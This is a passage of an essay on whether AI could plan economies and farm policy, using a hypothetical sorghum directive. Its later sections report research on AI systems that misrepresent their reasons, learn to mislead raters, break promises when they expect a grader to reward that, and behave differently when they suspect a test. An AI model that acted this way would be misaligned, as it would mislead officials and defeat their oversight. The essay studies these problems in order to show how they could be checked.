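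Multiplying equality by output fixes an exchange rate between the two, so the score isn't a neutral compromise. If it used the square root of equality instead, A would win by about 71 to 67. Data about the economy can't settle which score is right, because the two differ over how much output a society should give up for more equality. The ranking also depended on the score in the AI Economist's experiments. The Saez schedule always beat US federal rates on the score that adds up utilities, but the federal rates often beat Saez on equality times productivity.

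Wang and colleagues left even more of this choice to the AI. They judged the results by equality multiplied by productivity, but they instructed TaxAgent to choose rates "to build a society that you consider best for society". A government that gave such an instruction would be letting the AI choose the goal as well as write the directive.

Each of these scores is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of what people care about, and it can leave out something important. Young and colleagues' first plans, for example, cut carbon mainly by turning cropland into forest, because the score did not include food. The researchers saw that this could cause food shortages and added a penalty for changing cropland. One of the new plans then kept slightly more of the crops but removed more pasture, because the score still did not include meat or milk. The search worked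 correctly both times. A reviewer of such a plan would need to ask what else people get from the land that the score leaves out.

The 3% increase in food per hectare promised in the sorghum directive is also a proxy. A plan could achieve it by growing grain that few people want to eat or by draining the groundwater that the next decade's harvests need.

### Letting people vote on the rule

Researchers can avoid writing a formula for welfare by rewarding the system for winning votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind did this with a four-player game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round, one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each. Everyone decided how much to put into a common fund, the fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

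The team recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted, and used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which they wanted for a final round with more money at stake. The team used data from these games to improve the imitations, then repeated the process.

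The learned rule won 66% of the vote against an equal split and 61% against a rule that paid people in proportion to what they put in. It won only 54.5% against a rule that rewarded people for the share of their own coins they gave, and the two were about level when the starting coins were most unequal. It also won 63% of the vote against volunteers whom the team had trained to divide the money. The learned rule mostly rewarded the share people gave, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. It depended only on the current round's coins, so Koster and colleagues could draw it as a chart and explain why people liked it.

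The players had tried both rules before voting and could see what each had paid them. Voters choosing between two national farm plans would have to rely on forecasts for at least one of them. A majority can also vote for rules that exploit the minority. In one of Karten and colleagues' simulations, two of three workers kept electing each other as planner and left the third about 25% worse off. Koster and colleagues acknowledged this danger and rejected "AI government". They presented their method as a way to design policies, with elected people still deciding whether to carry them out.

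### Why success in a simulation may not carry over

A planner that predicts a policy's effects from how people behaved under the old policy may be wrong, because the new policy can change that behaviour. This is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who made the argument in 1976. Suppose grain traders hold large private stocks because the state holds only 60 days' worth. If the state raises its reserve to 95 days, the traders may cut their stocks by 20 days' worth. The country then gains 15 days of grain instead of 35, and a model fitted to the old records would not have predicted the traders' cut.

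Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch, who found the effect modest in models of monetary policy, with Lindé, who argued that a standard test cannot detect it in small samples. Small policy changes are probably safer. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on earlier arguments that the public may take a long time to notice such changes and so to react to them. This is awkward for AI planners, because much of their appeal lies in finding policies unlike any a government has tried.

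Zheng and colleagues claimed that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt to every new tax. The workers did adapt, and even learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. But the simulation did not let them emigrate, start a company or work for cash, and their only goals were coins and rest. Their adaptation addresses the critique only to the extent that they have the same goals and options as real people.

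Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second rule on players that maximised their own winnings, instead of players that imitated humans. When real people tried both rules, 57% preferred the one trained on the imitators. The other rule was less popular even though, when players started with unequal coins, it gave most of the money to the three poorer ones, because the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out.

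Language models do not reliably solve this problem. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 of them play residents of a simulated Nepali town and gave 20 of these residents 5,000 rupees each. The recipients spent only 3–4% of the money, while human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. They had just 13 simulated days to spend it, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a planner who used this town to test cash payments in a recession would conclude that the payments barely help shops. Switching to another language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so the advice a planner gets could depend on which model plays the townspeople.

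Searching also makes a simulator's errors worse, because the plan with the highest score is often one that the simulator overrates. Suppose a ministry tests 1,000 planting plans, none of which is better than the current one. If the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the top-scoring plan will typically appear to raise yields by about 3.2%, slightly more than the gain promised in the sorghum directive. Testing more plans makes the false gain larger, so a ministry should test the winner on a simulator or data not used to choose it.

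Young and colleagues met a related problem when choosing their predictor. One type of model was slightly more accurate on the worldwide records but failed badly on large changes in land use, which are rare in those records and which the prescriptors often proposed. They therefore picked a neural network that handled large changes better. Good accuracy on past data can hide this weakness, since an optimiser tends to move away from the situations the data cover.

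Those data also reflect the decisions of the people who produced them. If farmers mostly planted sorghum in dry fields, the records will link sorghum with poor harvests, and a model without data on which fields were dry may treat sorghum as the cause. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes this as a difference between two research traditions. Economists usually have to work with records of choices that people made for reasons the data may not show, while reinforcement learning researchers usually have a simulator in which they can try any action as often as they like. An AI that plans for a real country has the economists' problem, even if it uses reinforcement learning. Choosing at random which districts plant sorghum would break the link between the crop and dry fields, but ministries have rarely done this, so the records contain few such experiments.

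## Could a central machine know enough to direct an economy and its farms?

A planning system needs facts as well as a simulator and a score. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could ever know enough. That year Ludwig von Mises, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and farm. People there can still buy bread with money, but nobody buys or sells tractors or steel, so these goods have no real prices.

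Suppose planners can build a grain silo from either 100 tonnes of steel or 400 tonnes of concrete. If steel costs 700 coins a tonne and concrete costs 100, the steel silo would cost 70,000 coins and the concrete one 40,000. Without those prices, engineers can confirm that both silos would stand, but they can't work out which would leave less for everything else the country could build. Mises concluded that socialist planners would be guessing, however clever and honest they were.

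The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for steel, raise it if factories ordered more than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up in the yards. In theory, this leads to the same prices as a competitive market.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument to what planners could know. He wrote that the facts about resources and preferences are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle on Thursdays. If one mind had all the facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But such knowledge can't enter statistics, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. A ministry's figure for "wheat land", for example, combines fields that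 flood with fields that drain.

Hayek thought decisions should therefore stay with the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the mine.

### Too much data, or knowledge that does not exist yet

Hayek's argument can be read as a claim about computation: the facts exist, but they are too many and change too fast for planners to collect and process. Better computers would weaken this objection and might remove it. According to *Max* (Parson 2020), Lange's last reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the problem easy.

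The epistemic reading is harder to answer because some knowledge is a skill that people can't put into words, and some arises only when people trade or try something. Hayek's 1945 essay is mostly about knowledge that somebody already has, and his later work more fully develops the idea that people discover new facts through competition. But the economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, finds both ideas in the essay and argues that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with the knowledge Hayek had in mind.

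The sorghum directive depends on both kinds of facts. A computer can handle rainfall data from 40,000 fields. But until a baker sells sorghum bread at four-fifths of the price of wheat bread, city families themselves may not know whether they will eat it.

### Why AI might favour the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI makes central control more efficient. Their model can describe a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, and they use it to compare the results when headquarters owns the cafés and when the managers do.

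Each manager can put effort into things that no contract fully covers, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three parties later divide the income by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. A manager who owns her café could still earn something from her effort after a quarrel with headquarters, but she could not if headquarters owned it. Having that fallback raises her share, so she works harder.

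Central ownership has an advantage of its own, because headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. Let λ be how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés instead of hers alone. Let *s* be the share of the return on her effort that she could get without headquarters. The parts of her incentive that depend on ownership come to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + *s*/2 if the managers do. Headquarters' own incentive is at least as strong when it is the owner, so central ownership is sure to produce more if

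λ > 1 + 3*s*

With *s* = 0.4, coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.2.

To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that each manager's local knowledge can't be transferred and that her café is worthless without it. Headquarters gains nothing by owning the cafés, since it can't run either one without its manager, but the managers still lose their fallback if it does. In this case, local ownership produces more however large λ is.

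AI changes the result through two channels. It can codify local knowledge, by turning sales records, sensor readings and recordings of skilled workers into data that headquarters can own. The condition above then applies again. AI also raises the amount of information that headquarters can process. If there are *N* local units and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of them, the condition becomes

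λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *s*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 1,000 farms and *s* = 0.3, a ministry that can coordinate 100 of them needs λ above 13, which is hardly plausible. If it can coordinate all 1,000, λ only needs to be above 1.3.

Most of the evidence comes from American retailers. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields set when each store mixed dough and handed out free samples. The chain's co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of the American market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger.

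These cases show that decisions can move to headquarters when information becomes easier to obtain. Most of them predate modern AI, though, and mergers or cheap imports may also have helped large retailers grow. They are even weaker evidence about governments. If Walmart's headquarters stocks the wrong shovels, customers go to another shop and headquarters soon finds out. And the parties in the model choose their ownership arrangement together because it increases their combined gain, whereas a farmer bound by a directive has not agreed to it.

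### Objections to the central machine

AI can also move knowledge from the centre to individuals. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a discussion of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has plenty of unspoken knowledge about marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. A farmer could likewise combine the ministry's climate forecasts with what she knows about her own fields, so the ministry would have one less reason to choose her crops.

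Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Decisions are much more interdependent among farms that irrigate from the same river than among farms that rely on rain, so the case for central control may be stronger for water than for crops. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports sweeping conclusions about command economies.

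Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that large companies can plan when nations can't because companies buy and sell in outside markets, and the prices there let them work out whether each division makes a profit. Davidson takes this argument from the economist Murray Rothbard, who concluded that a single firm owning everything would have no prices to calculate with.

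The sorghum directive leaves the markets for wheat and sorghum in place, so this objection does not defeat it. But the objection would grow stronger as the system issued more directives. If it also set fertiliser subsidies, import quotas and the reserve's buying price, its own decisions would increasingly determine the prices it learned from.

Davidson also distinguishes information, which a machine can collect, from knowledge that exists only when someone has to choose. The economist Lynne Kiesling gives the example of a can of sparkling water. A person asked in the abstract what she would pay for one may have no idea, but she finds out after walking five miles in the heat. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, similarly argues that prediction differs from discovery and simulated prices from market prices, but accepts that AI strengthens the case for some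 kinds of planning.

Davidson goes too far when he describes AI as entirely backward-looking. He relied partly on 2023 research by Yadlowsky and colleagues, which found that language models generalised poorly beyond their training data, and later systems have produced new results. But even an inventive AI cannot find out whether people will buy sorghum bread unless somebody bakes it. It could arrange trials, with different crops in different districts and different prices in different towns. A central system that learned this way would be copying the variety that Hayek valued in markets, and a single national planting order would remove much of the variety it could learn from.

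The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that more data will make social life predictable. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) summarises his argument. He cites a contest in which 160 research teams used machine learning to predict how families' lives would turn out. Despite years of detailed records, the models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein concedes that AI might give accurate ranges of probability. That matters for planning, because a grain ministry needs to predict the consumption of millions of people, which is far steadier than one family's fortunes. The contest is more relevant to the farmers who receive the directive, because a system could predict the northern harvest correctly but predict poorly which farms the switch to sorghum would bankrupt.

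Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that a planning AI would have to predict other AIs. Grain traders would use their own systems to guess the next directive and buy ahead of it, so the planner would need to predict those guesses. Robson and Tosi think this makes central planning impossible. That seems too strong, since central banks set interest rates while traders try to guess them. But a more capable planner won't necessarily predict better, because the traders' systems will improve too.

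### Max, the planner with unlimited computing power

Parson imagines an AI called Max with as much computing power as it needs to direct an economy. People in this economy still work, manage firms and choose what to buy. Parson compares three ways Max could run it.

"Quantity Max" sends every firm its supplies and an output quota. Even if all deliveries match perfectly, managers have information that Max lacks, and they have interests of their own. They can lower quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their workers. Max could give more detailed orders, but then there would be less point in having managers. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, which comes from how people use the freedom and private information they still have.

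"Price Max" sets every price and lets managers keep much of the profit, which gives them a reason to use what they know. But it must work out millions of prices that a market would have supplied. Parson therefore prefers "Pigovian Max", named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders. Under it, buyers and sellers agree on their own price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to cover the effects on everyone else.

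Fertiliser is one of Parson's examples. Suppose a bag costs 40 coins and does 10 coins' worth of damage to a river. A tax of 10 coins raises the price to 50, so a farmer who gains 60 coins' worth of crops from the bag still buys it, while one who gains 45 stops. To set the tax, Max has to estimate the damage to the river, but it doesn't need to know what the bag is worth on each field.

The order to move 12% of northern wheat land to sorghum comes from a Quantity Max. A farmer could obey it by planting the sorghum on her worst land and hardly weeding it. A satellite could confirm that she planted sorghum, but would have more trouble measuring her effort.

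The order is also wasteful when farms differ. Suppose a wet farm and a dry farm each have 100 hectares, and switching a hectare to sorghum costs the wet farm 200 coins and the dry farm 20. If each must switch 12 hectares, the total cost is 2,640 coins. If the ministry instead pays 50 coins per hectare of sorghum, for up to 24 hectares in all, the dry farm switches all 24 and the cost of switching is 480 coins. The ministry gets the same amount of sorghum without having to know which farm is dry.

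A subsidy is riskier if the country badly needs a certain amount of sorghum, because the ministry can't be sure how many farmers will accept. It could ask farmers to bid for the payments and raise its offer until it had enough land. The cut in the fertiliser subsidy is already close to Parson's preferred method, though 8% is the right size only if the system has estimated the damage well. A central system could be fairly good at setting the size of the 95-day reserve, because the government buys and stores the grain itself, and no farmer's private knowledge can settle how much a country should keep.

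Parson sees dangers in Pigovian Max as well. People might distort their deals if they knew an adjustment was coming. A system that sets a separate tax for every transaction could also penalise people for their religion or their bad temper, if whoever controlled it counted these as harms to others.

### The case for simple rules

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) would rather have governments rely on a few old rules: the first person to possess a thing owns it, people may exchange what they own, and they must keep their agreements. People can apply these rules without knowing much about the economy, and farmers remain free to act on what they know.

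Fernández-Villaverde bases his case partly on a shortage of data. By his rule of thumb, a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples, while the United States had 292 reliable quarterly figures for national output between 1947 and 2019. Newer systems can learn from fewer examples, but the historical record can't be extended, and figures from the 1950s describe a very different economy. He also raises the Lucas critique, which applies to simulated tax planners too.

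He considers incentives the most serious barrier, and uses his own economics department as an example. Assigning courses to about 32 teachers takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor who wouldn't mind teaching a large new course has no reason to admit it, since the extra work brings no extra pay. If the department asked everyone to name a price for each course, the professors would exaggerate, and no algorithm could calculate the best timetable from their answers.

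The same could happen if farmers bid for sorghum payments, although bidders gain less by exaggerating when there are many of them. A professor who is one of two people able to teach a course can push up its price, but one grower among 20,000 who asks too much will lose the payment to a neighbour.

Fernández-Villaverde's explanation for why the old rules work is less convincing. He compares the history of Western law to reinforcement learning, in which trial and error kept the rules that made people better off. But rules can also survive because they suit whoever has the power to enforce them. The old rules also leave gaps. When two people freely trade a bag of fertiliser, the village downstream has no say, and rules on ownership and contract don't determine how much grain a country should store. A government needs further policy for these matters, but it could be short, such as a published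 tax per kilogram of nitrogen.

### Farming by decree

Sri Lanka tried a sweeping farm directive without any AI. In his 2019 election campaign, Gotabaya Rajapaksa promised to move the country to organic farming over ten years. Once he was president, his government instead banned imports of chemical fertiliser and pesticides all at once, announcing the ban in late April 2021 and putting it into effect in early May. The government gave public health as its reason, but the country was also short of dollars and was spending hundreds of millions a year on fertiliser imports.

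The farmers foresaw the problem. When the Sri Lankan think tank Verité Research surveyed them in July 2021, nearly two thirds supported a move to organic farming, but most of these supporters wanted more than a year to make it. About 85% of those who used chemical fertiliser expected much smaller harvests without it. Their expectation was reasonable, because urea is 46% nitrogen and compost is often only 1–2%. A farmer would need roughly three tonnes of compost to replace the nitrogen in 100 kilograms of urea.

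The government lifted most of the ban in late November 2021, when much of the main rice crop was already planted. According to official estimates, that season's harvest fell to about 1.9 million tonnes from about 3.1 million a year earlier. Farmers had sown a similar area, so yields fell by more than a third. Fertiliser remained scarce after the ban ended, because it had become much more expensive worldwide and Sri Lanka was running out of foreign currency.

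The farmers predicted the fall in yields, and a good forecasting system would have too. Its forecast would have prevented the failure only if Rajapaksa had believed it, and he did not believe the farmers. An AI with binding authority, scored on food production, would probably never have issued the ban. An AI told to save foreign currency that year might have issued it, unless its score also counted the rice that the country would later have to import.

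In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott studied large state schemes that failed, many of them in farming. Scott argues that officials simplify a place so that they can measure and control it from a distance, and so override the practical local skill that made it work. He calls this skill *metis*, a Greek word for cunning. One of his examples is the Native American advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are as big as a squirrel's ear. Farmers who follow it plant earlier in an early spring and later in a late one, which they could not do if a ministry fixed the planting date.

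AI could probably handle that example. The leaves are a rough measure of how warm the season has been, and a cheap sensor with a good forecast might do better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's point about codifying local knowledge applies here, and a central system that used such data would avoid some of the mistakes Scott describes. In Tanzania, for example, the government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976, often close to roads and far from their fields. Good soil and water maps and a simple estimate of walking times would have shown that many of the sites were unsuitable.

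Prediction would have helped less in the German forests of the 18th and 19th centuries. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easy to count and at first grew very well. Later generations of trees grew worse, with losses of 20–30% in some places, partly because the new forests lacked the variety of plants and animals that had kept the soil fertile. The decline took about a century to become obvious. An AI trained on the records of the time would have had data only on the successful first planting, because nobody had yet grown a second. Keeping some of the old woodland would have limited the damage and given the foresters something to compare the spruce with.

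Scott also stresses that the worst schemes needed a state willing to use force and a population too weak to resist it, and forecasts remove neither condition. Acemoglu makes this point with the famine of the early 1930s, which by his figure killed five million Ukrainians. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible. Better harvest predictions would have helped Stalin take more.

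## Can people check a directive by reading the AI's reasons?

Sri Lanka's farmers could judge the fertiliser ban because it concerned fields they knew. The sorghum directive comes with 4,000 pages of reasons. Even if they are well written, an official who reads them still has to find out whether the AI based the directive on them, whether they are true, and whether she is able to judge them.

Suppose the stated reasons are that northern springs are getting drier, that sorghum survives a dry spring better than wheat, and that moving 12% of the land to sorghum will therefore protect the harvest. All of this could be true without having influenced the choice. Perhaps the ministry approved changes below 15% in past years and sent back larger ones, and the system learned to stay under that limit. The official could check every rainfall figure and find nothing wrong. She would discover the problem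 only when wet springs returned and the system kept recommending sorghum.

The stated reasons may be the real ones and still be false. The system may have relied on the rainfall records, as stated, but the weather service had moved a gauge to a drier hillside ten years earlier. Somebody who knows the hillside could catch this. The reasons may also be both real and true but depend on an estimate, on page 2,700, of how grain traders in three countries will react. If nobody in the ministry can assess that estimate, the official may approve the directive anyway because the parts she could follow were sound.

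An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. A directive can be good without a faithful explanation, but having one helps the ministry predict what the system will do next. For example, if dry springs led to the choice, a run of wet springs should reverse it. If something else led to the choice, the 4,000 pages are little help in predicting next year's directive.

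### Do models disclose what drove their answers?

Most leading language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons to compare this text with, so they supply a reason and check whether the text mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

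In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, or that the model chose B in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

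These rates look much better than those from 2025, but part of the improvement probably comes from how they were measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Scoring the same runs differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some of the switches in answers may also have been due to chance, since almost any change to a question can alter a model's answer. A ministry that buys a system with a "faithfulness score" of 85% would need to know who scored it and how.

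Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 36% of the time. In a ministry, both the opinions of authorities and a system's own past positions are likely to influence its recommendations. A system that recommended 12% last year might recommend it again for that reason alone, but cite rainfall in its explanation.

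Young also searched the working text and the final answer separately for words that referred to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The 4,000 pages are a final answer, so officials should ask for the working text as well.

A model's stated reasons can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), one sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. A planning system might answer yes to both "Should the north grow less wheat?" and "Should the north grow more?", with a page of plausible reasons for each. The reasons are more faithful in models that reason at length before answering, but still not entirely faithful.

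### Changing a reason to see whether it mattered

In faithful reasoning, the question shapes the model's chain of thought, which shapes the answer. But a model can also go straight from the question to the answer, bypassing its chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that the written reasoning may look sufficient in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't necessarily reveal the shortcut.

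*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a better test. Researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the chain of thought and see whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implied. The ministry could give its system the same data but with wetter springs. If the recommendation falls from 12% to 4%, the result supports the rainfall explanation. If it falls only to 11%, something else accounts for most of the choice. The official still has to guess what, and she will not find an unwritten rule about staying under 15% unless she thinks to test for it.

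It would help if readers could see which steps in the reasoning mattered most. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by its "advantage":

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the chance that the model reaches its final answer when it continues from the text so far, *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after the model adds step *a* to that text. Du and colleagues estimated these chances by having the model finish the problem 50 times from each point.

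In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One remark made no difference to the answer, while the other led it to a sign error and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks looked equally important. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps, capable ones beat a simple baseline but scored far below the maximum that noise in the estimates would allow. Special training helped a lot with chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. The experiments mainly used small models on mathematics problems, so the results may not carry over exactly to farm policy. However, a reader of the sorghum directive has no answer key to check it against, as there is for mathematics problems.

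Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that such reasoning has helped catch models gaming their training tasks. An official who finds "keep the change under 15%" in the AI's reasoning has learned something important, but not finding it would prove little.

The working text may become less useful, though. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites a report from OpenAI that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening,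 some faster than expected.

### What interpretability can and cannot show

If the text leaves out the real reasons, researchers can look for them inside the model. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works, and interpretability research tries to find out what they represent. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into parts people could understand and to explain how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more priority to work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved so difficult. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A ministry is unlikely to get a full account soon of why its system chose 12% rather than 9%.

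Partial accounts are already possible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model had internally treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the team supported these findings with independent methods.

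The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, but a fluent description could still be wrong.

If the ministry used such a tool and found the idea "the panel rejects anything above 15%" active while the system settled on 12%, it would have good reason to hold the directive back and investigate. If the tool showed only soil and rainfall, officials should give that result less weight, because the tool can miss ideas and finding an idea doesn't show how much it contributed to the choice. Lindsey considers such tools too unreliable to be the main safeguard, although Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them.

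Interpretability also can't show that a reason is true. Data from the rain gauge on the drier hillside would probably look like any other rainfall data inside the model, so somebody would still have to visit the hillside to check the data.

### Training on approval

Developers train many models on human ratings, which makes the models more likely to produce the kinds of output that people rated highly. Suppose raters have ten minutes to judge each farm plan. They approve 60% of the sound plans, which come with messy but honest explanations, and 75% of the flawed plans, which come with tidy ones. Training will then favour the flawed plans, even if nobody wants this or intends to deceive anyone. It rewards reasons that convince the raters, and these are the right reasons only to the extent that raters can tell right reasons from wrong ones.

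*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrated this with much weaker models than today's. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text, or to judge computer programs. Training the models on human approval made them more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the text questions and 18 for the programs. Among other things, the models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers.

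A more capable model might go further and work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to please the grader and a model that aims to do the job behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences.

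Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it thought would earn a reward.

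A released model would normally have had safety training, and the increase during training varied from task to task. The result is still a warning for a ministry. Højmark and colleagues count anything that judges a model's output as a grader, including a monitor used after deployment, so the panel that approves directives would be one too. If the developer also trained the system on the panel's decisions, each round of training would teach it more about which objections the panel raises and which it misses. The ministry could reduce this danger by keeping the panel's decisions out of the training data.

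### How well AI persuades people about policy

Experiments on AI persuasion give some reason to doubt that officials can tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good. In 2025, Bai and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* on three experiments with 4,829 people, about policies such as a carbon tax. Messages written by language models moved opinion by a few points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as messages written by ordinary people. The AI's messages were more persuasive when readers thought the author had used facts and logical reasoning.

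Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points out of 100, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive setup were inaccurate.

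Spot checks would often miss errors at that rate. If 6 of 20 claims are wrong and an official checks two at random, there is a 48% chance that both are correct. Finding no errors would therefore be rather poor evidence that the text was accurate.

The models in Hackenburg's study were instructed to persuade, and a planning system might not be. But training a system on approval pushes it in a similar direction. The study's participants were also members of the public. A panel of agronomists would presumably be harder to mislead about sorghum, but it might be no harder to mislead about how grain traders will react.

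### When the model suspects a test

A ministry could test its system with an invented drought and check whether its plans and explanations are sound. A pass is weaker evidence if the system can tell that the drought is invented. Suppose 10% of such systems have a hidden fault, such as aiming for the panel's approval instead of a good harvest. Systems without a fault always pass, and faulty ones pass 30% of the time if they treat the drought as real. A pass then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3%. But if faulty systems recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

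The possibility of being tested often comes up in current models' reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2's reasoning raised the possibility that it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This matters beyond farm policy because AI companies base release decisions partly on such tests, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out.

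A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic used tools that read the model's activations to look for effects on behavior. These tools linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how much to discount a good test result.

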